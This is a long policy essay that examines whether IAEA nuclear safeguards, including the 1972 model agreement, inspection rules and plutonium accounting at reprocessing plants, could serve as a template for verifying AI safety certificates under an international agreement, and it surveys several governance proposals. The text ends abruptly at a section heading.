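# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a template for verifying AI under an international agreement

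## What nuclear safeguards check and what an AI safety certificate would claim

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a short post by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority for future AI systems far more capable than any human expert. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Politicians and researchers have since taken up the comparison. Some of them want an international agreement under which a developer could deploy a powerful model only after showing, by a mathematical proof or a documented argument, that it is safe. How far nuclear safeguards can serve as a template for such a rule depends on what the IAEA checks, which is narrower than the comparison suggests.

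The authority in the 2023 proposal would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems meet safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys them. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use would do much to make this workable. Companies could start meeting such requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and each country would decide what an AI may say. Tracking computing power resembles what IAEA inspectors do with uranium, but testing a system against a safety standard differs from their work, because safeguards inspectors do not judge whether a reactor is safe to run.

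The comparison persists partly because Altman keeps making it. He named the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in the same month as the OpenAI post, and he repeated the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). There are better reasons too. Both technologies have peaceful and destructive uses, and for people who fear a global catastrophe from AI, nuclear weapons are the obvious example of a comparable danger that governments have tried to manage. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the world's chemical weapons inspectorate, cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has already governed. The IAEA also shows that rival powers could set up an inspectorate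 during the Cold War.

In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy called an AI counterpart of the IAEA unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as the better model, because governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start, while AI is already part of daily life. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, accepts some of these contrasts but thinks they rest on too tidy a version of nuclear history. After the Second World War, it took more than a decade to create the first international nuclear authority, and several of the people involved doubted that anyone could stop the bomb from spreading. Even the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was negotiated.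 On her account, the instruments that survived were those that states would accept, which were not always the most foolproof.

### The IAEA's two statements about a state

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations in December 1953, and the IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to control it. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces how the agency's control work grew. The main legal basis for that work today is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and each must conclude an agreement that lets the IAEA verify the promise. The treaty also requires its parties to pursue the elimination of nuclear weapons. Its prohibition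 is fairly narrow, because a state without nuclear weapons may still use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes, such as propelling a submarine.

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks under these agreements. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards procedures in 1959 for JRR-3, a research reactor in Japan that ran on Canadian uranium. If inspectors at such a reactor can confirm that all the fuel is still on the site, they can conclude that nobody has diverted it, meaning removed it from peaceful use. If fuel is missing, diversion is possible. But the fuel count can balance even if the operator puts other uranium, which the state never declared, in or around the core to produce plutonium. To catch that, inspectors have to look for undeclared material.

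The IAEA therefore tries to make two statements about a state. The first is that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, which inspectors establish by counting and measuring what the state has declared. The second is that there are "no indications of undeclared nuclear material and activities", as an IAEA report on Iran (2025) words it. This means that a search found nothing, so its value depends on where the IAEA could look and how thoroughly it searched.

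The results for 2024 give an idea of how much harder it is to verify that a state has no undeclared nuclear material than to verify what it has declared. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states that year. Of these, 182 had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of a state's nuclear material under IAEA checks, and 137 of the 182 also had an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. For 75 of the 137, the IAEA concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which covers both the declared material and the absence of undeclared material. For another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. This does not mean it suspected those states of hiding material. Still, even with more than sixty years of inspection experience, the IAEA reached the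 full conclusion for only about two in five of the states under safeguards.

Sometimes the IAEA cannot make even the first statement. The European Union noted, in a statement published by its diplomatic service (the EEAS), that the agency had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

A finding of non-compliance also has limited force by itself. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to put matters right and informs the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, authorise force. Safeguards were meant to give other states warning. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada first called for them in a November 1945 declaration, in which they conceded that no such system could by itself provide a guarantee against a nation bent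 on aggression.

### The claim in an AI safety certificate

A verified-AI requirement is a rule that a developer may deploy an AI system only if an accepted proof or safety case shows that the system meets a stated safety requirement. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards. One of its two principles, quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each successive capability threshold. Like a verified-AI requirement, this puts the burden of evidence on the developer, but it applies to progress in capability and not specifically to deployment. The new post is vaguer than OpenAI's earlier one about who would judge the evidence. According to InfoCom's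 *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

The evidence could be a proof or a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. A developer might prove that the software in an insulin pump never orders more than a fixed hourly dose, whatever readings the sensor sends. In a safety case, a developer might argue that a chatbot gives an amateur no real help in making a nerve agent, because chemists spent weeks trying to extract usable instructions from it and failed.

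A certificate issued on either basis would make the same general claim, that system *M* meets safety specification *S* as long as assumptions *A* hold. *S* states precisely what the system must or must not do. In a proof, *A* includes a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the insulin pump, *S* is the dose limit, and *A* includes the assumption that the motor delivers what the software orders. If the motor jams open, the patient gets an overdose and the proof is still correct. The same happens if the limit is too high for a small child because nobody wrote that case into *S*.

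The IAEA's claim concerns where a substance is, and the certificate's claim concerns how a system will behave.

| | IAEA safeguards conclusion | AI safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The location and use of nuclear material | The behaviour of a system |
| Period | The past year | All future use within the stated conditions |
| Yardstick | The state's declarations, and the inspectors' own measurements and searches | A safety specification, under stated assumptions |
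| Ways to be wrong | Faulty measurements; material that the search missed | A harm that the specification omits; an assumption that fails in use; a flaw in the argument |

Safeguards also require judgement, because IAEA analysts combine satellite images with other information when they search for undeclared activities. But they are judging a physical fact, such as whether plutonium is in a store. With a certificate, people first have to agree on what would count as harm, and then on what the argument may assume about the world. Two competent reviewers could accept every line of the insulin proof and still disagree about whether the pump is safe.

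An AI inspectorate would also need something like the IAEA's two statements. A certificate for one model is of little use if the company runs a different model on its servers, and it does nothing about undeclared models elsewhere. Inspectors would have to establish that the certified system is the deployed one and that no uncertified system is in use, and both are questions about inventory. Under an agreement that required verified AI, the inspectorate would therefore have to do the IAEA's kind of work and also make a claim about how a system behaves, which the IAEA never has to do.

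In a November 2026 post, OpenAI favours basing the capability thresholds in such an agreement on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, together with other evaluations. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Even a measure without these problems would only show how capable a model is. An authority could use it to decide when to ask for evidence of safety, but not to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

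Four features of AI make the nuclear template hard to apply. First, anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can copy them exactly and leave the original in place. Second, no scarce material limits who can build a dangerous AI system the way plutonium and highly enriched uranium limit who can build a bomb. Third, developers replace their models within weeks, so the evidence for one model may be out of date before an authority has finished reading it. Fourth, an inspector cannot weigh safety, whereas the IAEA can plan its checks around figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb.

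### What the comparison can teach

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics of an "IAEA for AI" tend to reject the idea too quickly because of differences like these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched two large scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "IAEA", "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed that existing law cover particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

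The 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of nuclear technology, security strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. They largely agree that nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, strategically important and capable of great harm. They also largely agree that AI differs in being intangible, faster-moving, mostly privately owned and harder to verify, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

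Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not depend on AI resembling nuclear technology. Some authors borrow concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into a theory of how states might deter one another from seizing a lead in superintelligence by threatening each other's AI infrastructure. Others look for warnings in nuclear history. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they expect rivals to see similar AI proposals the same way. The comparison can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since governments once debated giving up control of atomic energy.

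Several authors concluded that agreements should govern chips because traditional arms-control inspection works badly on software. Baker argues that if states focus on hardware and prepare the methods early, verifying AI agreements might become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. Sastry and colleagues also argue for controlling computing power, but they say the approach is limited because chips emit no radiation for a detector to find and the release of trained weights has no nuclear equivalent.

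The review's inclusion criteria favour scholars who found the comparison worth pursuing, and much of the sharpest criticism appeared in magazines and newspapers, which Hatz cites but did not target in her search. The 43 works are good evidence of how scholars use the analogy but weaker evidence that the lessons they draw are right, since most of those lessons concern institutions that nobody has built yet. Learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is useful only if it helps identify something that might work, as the argument about chips does.

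Hatz places the works that come closest to a verified-AI requirement in the group on domestic regulation, not among the proposals for international bodies. Wasil and colleagues take from nuclear power regulation the principle of "affirmative safety", under which the developer must demonstrate that its activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. National regulators apply that principle to nuclear power plants, while IAEA inspectors verify nuclear material across borders. A treaty with a verified-AI requirement would have to do both, and IAEA safeguards offer a precedent only for the cross-border verification.

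## The 1972 safeguards agreement and the AI agreements proposed so far

Nearly every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on the same model. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the model text in less than a year, in 1970 and 1971, and the agency issued it as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the corrected version of June 1972. The first 26 of the model's 116 paragraphs set out the obligations of the state and the IAEA to each other, and the rest set out how inspectors work. The model is the closest existing text to a draft agreement for an "IAEA for AI", so this section follows it from the state's promise to possible referral to the Security Council.

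### The state's undertaking

Under paragraph 1, the state accepts safeguards on all the uranium, plutonium and thorium in its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controls them. The safeguards are only for verifying that none of this material goes into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Paragraph 28 sets the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg.

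This objective does not involve permission, so a state does not wait for the IAEA's approval before it starts a reactor. Under the agency's older rules of 1968, which still apply to safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, the IAEA may not ask a state to stop building or running a plant unless the Board of Governors explicitly decides to. Inspectors reviewing a plant's design under those rules may consider only whether safeguards would work there. Under a verified-AI requirement, by contrast, a developer could not deploy a model until somebody had accepted the evidence. INFCIRC/153 has no language for giving such a decision to an international body.

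The undertaking also exempts some military uses. Under paragraph 14, a state can use nuclear material without safeguards for a military purpose that the treaty allows, such as submarine fuel. The state must tell the IAEA, promise that the material will not go into weapons, and agree with the agency on how long safeguards will not apply. It must also report how much material is outside safeguards, but the IAEA neither approves the military activity nor learns its secrets. If an AI agreement copied this clause, a government could avoid inspection of a model by moving it into a military programme. That would leave a much larger gap than the nuclear clause does, because some of the AI uses that people consider most dangerous, such as automated cyberattacks, are military.

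### National accounts and the first inventory

Under paragraph 7, the state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that system's findings. The state divides its plants into material balance areas, such as a whole reactor or one part of a factory. For each area it measures what arrives and what leaves, estimates the error in those measurements, and periodically counts the material present. Operators must keep their records for at least five years. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of this work and avoid duplicating it, but the IAEA also takes its own measurements.

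This division of labour might suit AI. A national authority could keep the register of large data centres and certified models, and international inspectors could check samples of it, which would save them much routine work. But nuclear safeguards are credible because an inspector can put a detector against a fuel assembly without relying on the state's figures. For a mathematical proof, inspectors could do the equivalent by rerunning the proof checker on their own computer. For a safety case, they would have to repeat some of the tests, which takes more skill and leaves more room for argument.

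Full safeguards apply to uranium only once it is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so ore in a mine is outside them. A state can also ask to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts towards that limit at its full weight. For uranium of weight *w* and enrichment *e* (the fraction that is uranium-235), the amount that counts is *w* × *e* if *e* is at least 0.2, and *w* × 5*e*² if it is lower. The limit is therefore reached with 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 80 kg enriched to 5%. The drafters made the allowance shrink as the material gets closer to what a weapon needs. Proposals to regulate AI above a certain amount of training computation have a similar aim, but training computation is a much rougher guide to a model's danger than enrichment is to uranium's.

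The state must send the IAEA an initial report listing all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. If the agreement takes effect on 10 March, the report is due by 30 April. The IAEA uses this list to build its inventory for the state, which it updates from later reports and its own findings.

An initial report can be incomplete and still be useful if inspectors can check it. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. IAEA laboratories analysed the chemistry of samples from the site and found signs of several operations over several years, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it had admitted. An initial report on AI would list models and data centres, but if a developer left out one model, there would be no chemical trace of it in the others.

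### Arrangements for each facility

INFCIRC/153 is general, so the state and the IAEA also negotiate Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out how the procedures apply to each plant. These negotiations are supposed to finish within 90 days. The state provides design information: what the plant does, how material moves through it, where the material can be measured and how the operator counts it. Inspectors may visit to check that the plant matches the description. If the operator wants to change the plant in a way that affects safeguards, the state has to tell the IAEA early enough for the agency to adjust its checks.

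Several paragraphs of the 1972 agreement protect the state's secrets. The IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs, and the state can refuse an individual inspector, although the Board may act if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. If the state regards a design document as especially sensitive, inspectors can read it on the state's premises without taking it away. The state can also ask for a special material balance area around a secret step in a process, so that inspectors measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing the step.

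Reading documents on site would carry over easily to AI, and a company would surely prefer it to sending model weights to Vienna. The closed box carries over less well. It works for plutonium because matter is conserved, so whatever went in and did not come out must still be inside. Inspectors watching the entrance to a data centre could not infer this about a model, because a copy can leave while the original stays.

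### Routine, ad hoc and special inspections

INFCIRC/153 provides for three types of inspection:

- **Ad hoc inspections** verify the initial report, changes since that report, and material that enters or leaves the country. Until the Subsidiary Arrangements are in place, they are how inspectors get into a plant.
- **Routine inspections** check that the state's reports match the operator's records, and that the material is where the records put it and in the recorded amount. Inspectors normally get access only to agreed points in the plant and to the records.
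- **Special inspections** go beyond this. The IAEA can seek one after the state reports an unusual loss, or when it considers the information it has from the state inadequate.

How much routine inspection the IAEA may carry out depends on the amount and type of material. A plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% may be inspected for up to 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is its inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of less enriched uranium counts for much less. A plant with a throughput of 900 kg of plutonium a year has an allowance of 900 inspector-days, and one four times as large gets only twice as many. For a reactor, the allowance is 50 inspector-days. An AI inspectorate would need a similar rule to avoid disputes with developers over the length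 of visits. It isn't clear what the equivalent of *E* would be, because a small update to a model that millions of people use may need more scrutiny than a very large model that stays in a laboratory.

Special inspections are the strongest tool in the 1972 agreement, but the IAEA has hardly ever used them. The state and the agency must first consult, and inspectors need the state's consent to visit additional places. Disputes can go to arbitration, unless the Board decides the matter is urgent and calls on the state to act at once. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Additional Protocol later made it easier for inspectors to visit undeclared places.

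Under the 1968 rules, nuclear inspectors also may not run a facility or direct its staff to carry out a particular operation. Someone who evaluates an AI model has to do roughly what these rules forbid, since the evidence in many safety cases comes from running the model, giving it hostile instructions and recording what it does. An AI treaty that copied the nuclear access rules would let inspectors count chips but not test models.

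### The yearly conclusion and referral

Under paragraph 30, the IAEA's technical conclusion from all this work is how much material is unaccounted for in each material balance area over a given period, and how accurate that figure is. Material unaccounted for is the difference between what the accounts show and what is physically there. Each year the public sees a sentence about each group of states, based on these figures and on a good deal of judgement about everything else the agency knows.

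Tests of AI models can also yield numbers with error limits. If evaluators try 10,000 times to get forbidden instructions out of a model and never succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.03% (3 divided by the number of attempts). But while the mass of plutonium doesn't depend on how inspectors weigh it, the success rate depends on the methods attackers use, and people who want to break a model will look for new ones. The 0.03% limit holds only if real attackers use methods similar to the evaluators'.

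If something is wrong, the director general reports to the Board. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report the case to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even if it has not found that the state diverted anything. The Board must first consider how much assurance the existing checks provide and give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration. The IAEA used similar wording in a letter to Iran of 29 January 2026, warning that without reports and access it could not conclude that there had been no diversion.

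Paragraph 19 may be the most useful paragraph for anyone drafting an AI agreement. Proving that a company secretly runs an uncertified model would be very hard. Under a similar rule, showing that the company has not let inspectors confirm which model it runs would be enough to start the process, and that would be much easier to show.

### Results for 2025

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2025, and its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to a report by the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad (2026) on the agency's latest annual Safeguards Statement. The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience,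 shared responsibility* (2026). The most recent figure for time in the field is from 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such sites, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. That is about ten days per site per year, but the average means little because the effort is concentrated on plants with plutonium or enriched uranium.

Xinhua gives the number of states as 191, which matches the IAEA's June 2025 count of states with safeguards agreements in force. The figure of 190 probably excludes North Korea, which still has an agreement on paper but does not let inspectors in.

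| States in 2025 | Number | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
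| Iran | 1 | Separate finding |
| Comprehensive agreement with the old exemption for small quantities | 11 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Safeguarded items remained in peaceful activities |
| Recognised nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Safeguarded material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows |

The number of states with the full conclusion did not change from 2024. Three other NPT states had no comprehensive agreement in force at the end of 2025, so the agency could draw no conclusion about them. According to the EEAS, Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, which should leave one state without an agreement.

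The 11 states without a conclusion show why exempting countries from checks would be risky in an AI agreement. In 1974 the IAEA standardised a protocol that suspended most inspections and reports for states with little or no nuclear material, because there was almost nothing to inspect. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, since the agency could not check whether a state still had little or nothing. Twenty years later the IAEA was still persuading states to change the old text, and it reported that Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol only in 2024. Negotiators of an AI agreement would be similarly tempted to exempt countries that have no large data centres, but data centres take much less time to build than a nuclear industry. An exemption that ended automatically would be safer than one that each state must agree to give up.

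### The nuclear-weapon states

The largest exemption is for nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT defines as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They do not have to accept safeguards. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* distinguishes their voluntary offer agreements from comprehensive agreements and from the item-specific agreements that India, Israel and Pakistan have.

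Under a voluntary offer, a state lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA selects some of them. The state may take material back out of safeguards. The United States and Britain announced the first offers in 1967, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put only their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In 2024 the IAEA selected 10 facilities across all five nuclear-weapon states, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. Inspectors worked at more than 1,300 sites worldwide that year.

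The exemption for nuclear-weapon states matters more for AI than any detail of the inspection rules. The NPT exempts both leading AI powers, the United States and China, and neither has accepted the comprehensive safeguards agreement that people cite as the model. An AI agreement that also exempted them would leave out most of the developers it was meant to cover. An agreement that covered them would have nothing like the NPT's basic bargain, in which most states agreed not to acquire a weapon they did not have in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. The United States and China would have to limit something they already possess and are competing to improve.

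Some arms control treaties do bind powerful states. Washington and Moscow opened missile bases to each other's inspectors under their bilateral treaties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to every member, including the five nuclear powers. These treaties are better templates than INFCIRC/153 for deciding which states an AI agreement should bind.

### Proposals that bind states, firms or laboratories

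AI proposals differ first in whom they would bind. OpenAI's 2023 post would put individual projects under an international authority. Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), argue for certifying states instead of firms or AI projects. An "International AI Organization" would check whether a country's rules for AI developers, and its enforcement of them, meet minimum international standards. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), by the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil, describes a more drastic proposal from the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. Work on superintelligence would take place in a secure joint laboratory, which Hogarth called the "Island", and states would ban it everywhere else. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported something similar.

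| Arrangement | Parties with duties | Object of the checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | States without nuclear weapons | Declared material, and signs of undeclared material | Accounts, measurements, seals, cameras, searches |
| OpenAI's authority | Projects above a threshold of capability or resources | Whether a system meets safety standards | Audits, tests, tracking of computing power and energy use |
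| Trager and colleagues' certification | States | National rules and their enforcement | The regulator's laws and record |
| Joint laboratory | All participating states | Unauthorised projects outside the laboratory | Signs of secret projects, such as large groups of chips |

Only the authority OpenAI proposed would itself judge whether a system is safe. The other two would leave that question to national regulators or to the scientists in the joint laboratory.

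Trager and colleagues propose enforcing certification through trade. States would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan borrows from bodies that already judge governments in this way, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. In aviation, international inspectors check national regulators rather than individual pilots. The US aviation regulator also assesses whether other countries' regulators meet the international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot open new routes to the United States.

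State certification would fit a verified-AI requirement fairly well. Each national regulator would decide whether to accept a proof or a safety case, and the international body would check whether the regulator requires one, has people who can read one, and has ever rejected one. Model weights would stay in the country. Since there is no agreed method for judging whether an AI system is safe, regulators could also try different methods under the same minimum standards.

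But the plan assumes that the government wants its companies to behave. Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect cheating by the government itself, which is why the IAEA uses the state's accounts but insists on its own measurements. A country with the world's leading AI company might well have excellent laws and a regulator that never refuses an application. An inspectorate that looked only at the regulator's record couldn't tell whether the regulator was lax or the applications were all good. To find out, it would have to examine some of the evidence itself, which would require most of the access that the plan was supposed to avoid. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so it has the same military gap as paragraph 14.

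Trade sanctions would affect most countries, but would have less effect on the United States, which designs the most advanced chips, and China, which has a huge domestic market. However, no single government could veto the sanctions.

Wasil also mentions "Chips for Peace", a plan under which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and control exports. It could begin without China, which would make it easier to start but less useful for verifying what China does. Other drafts rely on limiting chips, which inspectors can count.

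### Krawec's 24 tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the IAEA's tools one by one, whereas most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" concern the institution as a whole. It lists 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state. The tools draw on three streams of information: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news, satellite images and tips from other states. The agency gets much of its confidence from comparing these streams. For each tool, Krawec looks for an AI counterpart in model development and in computing power, and asks how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need many countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three tools at length and gives them different ratings.

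The IAEA's database of open sources has the highest rating, mainly because independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's consent. The IAEA's software searches the web for keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle, adds new items twice a day, and tags them by country and facility. Another program ranks the items by likely relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries for the countries in their portfolio. An AI version could gather model releases, research papers, patents and data on chip shipments.

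Voluntary reporting is rated medium. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for instance about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report more often than once a year. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, participation in outside audits and the detailed results of attempts to make a model misbehave. She expects companies to agree partly to head off stricter laws.

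The physical inventory listing, an itemised account of all the nuclear material in an area, gets a low rating. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory and cooling systems. Krawec thinks the idea is sound, but it needs a central body with the power to demand the reports, and no such body exists.

These ratings measure how easily a tool could be introduced now, without a treaty, not how well it would catch cheating. Material accountancy is a "measure of fundamental importance" in INFCIRC/153, and the inventory listing is one of accountancy's main inputs, while open sources serve mostly to corroborate. The hardware report rates low because the body it needs does not exist. A verified AI agreement would have to create that body, and the report might then become the most valuable of the three, though it still would not show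 which model the hardware was running. Of the AI counterparts Krawec discusses at length, only voluntary reporting would produce evidence about a model's safety, and the company chooses what to disclose.

### Wasil's doubts about enforcement

Wasil thinks international inspection is useful, but he asks what happens after inspectors find a violation. His one IAEA case is Iran, which the agency investigated after whistleblowers exposed secret nuclear work. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and negotiations then led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's programme and gave inspectors extensive access. The United States withdrew in 2018 after a change of president. In 2024 Wasil noted that the other parties were still maintaining the deal, but Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions in September 2025.

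Wasil's Syrian and Russian cases concern the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies the chemical weapons treaty. The organisation's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia used its position on the Security Council to block harsher measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but when Wasil wrote, the organisation had not opened an official investigation. Its rules allow a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice, which is stronger than anything in INFCIRC/153, but no member had ever asked for one by then.

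The cases support his point that enforcement depends on the great powers, though they are weaker evidence on whether inspection works. In Iran and Syria, the inspectors found the violation and governments disagreed about what to do. Enforcement would be harder for AI. The NPT exempts the same five states that hold vetoes on the Security Council. If an AI inspectorate referred the United States or China to the Council, the accused state could veto any sanctions. An agreement between them would therefore need another remedy, and the most plausible one is that each side would stop complying if the other did. That remedy requires evidence that both governments believe and that arrives quickly enough for them to act on it.

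Wasil does not expect an agreement to last forever. He thinks a joint laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years before it breaks up for political reasons, which could be long enough to learn how to build very capable systems safely. This is a reasonable aim for a pause in research. A verified-AI requirement depends more on progress in safety research in the meantime, because if researchers do not find better ways to prove or argue that a model is safe, regulators will have to choose between refusing every powerful model and accepting weak evidence.

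## Plutonium accounts at a reprocessing plant

Material unaccounted for, or MUF, is hardest to measure accurately at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. For much of the process, the plutonium flows in liquid through pipes behind thick concrete. Japan's Rokkasho plant can take in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, far more than any reprocessing plant the IAEA had safeguarded by 1987, when it began planning for Rokkasho. The owner had postponed the opening 19 times by about 2013, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, so the yearly figures below are for a plant at full capacity.

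Japan is also an easy country to inspect. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) counted six states with civilian reprocessing programmes, of which only Japan had no nuclear weapons, and called Japan's compliance with safeguards exemplary. Any gaps in the Rokkasho accounts therefore come from the difficulty of measuring plutonium, not from government obstruction.

### Balancing the books

Spent fuel reaches the plant as metal assemblies, each with its own number. Inspectors can count these, so the books for a store of whole assemblies should balance exactly. After the plant chops up the assemblies and dissolves the fuel in acid, both the operator and the inspectors have to measure the plutonium instead of counting assemblies.

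The first accurate measurement of plutonium takes place in the input accountability tank. Instruments measure the volume of liquid from the pressure of air bubbling through thin tubes that dip into it, and a laboratory measures the concentration of plutonium in a sample. Multiplying the two gives the mass. Small faults can spoil the measurement. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how air collected under the sheaths that steadied the tubes in the Rokkasho tank and distorted the pressure readings. Nobody noticed until commissioning, although the Japanese had built an exact copy of the tank beforehand to study how it behaved. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

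Until the fuel reaches this tank, the only figure for its plutonium content is the reactor operator's calculation. Inspectors separately track the gap between that calculation and the measurement in the tank as the "shipper/receiver difference".

Once a year, the operator takes a physical inventory of each material balance area, which establishes how much material is really there. Two inventories, one at each end of the year, close the balance:

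MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an area starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, sends out 7,930 kg as product and measured waste, and ends with 330 kg. Then MUF is 300 + 8,000 − 7,930 − 330 = 40 kg. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

In a plant that handles liquids and powders, MUF is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because every measurement has an error and some plutonium sticks to pipes and filters, where the operator can only estimate it. At a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, the IAEA found that the operator was filtering its samples before analysing them. The accounts therefore missed the plutonium in undissolved specks of fuel, which ended up in the waste.

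### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

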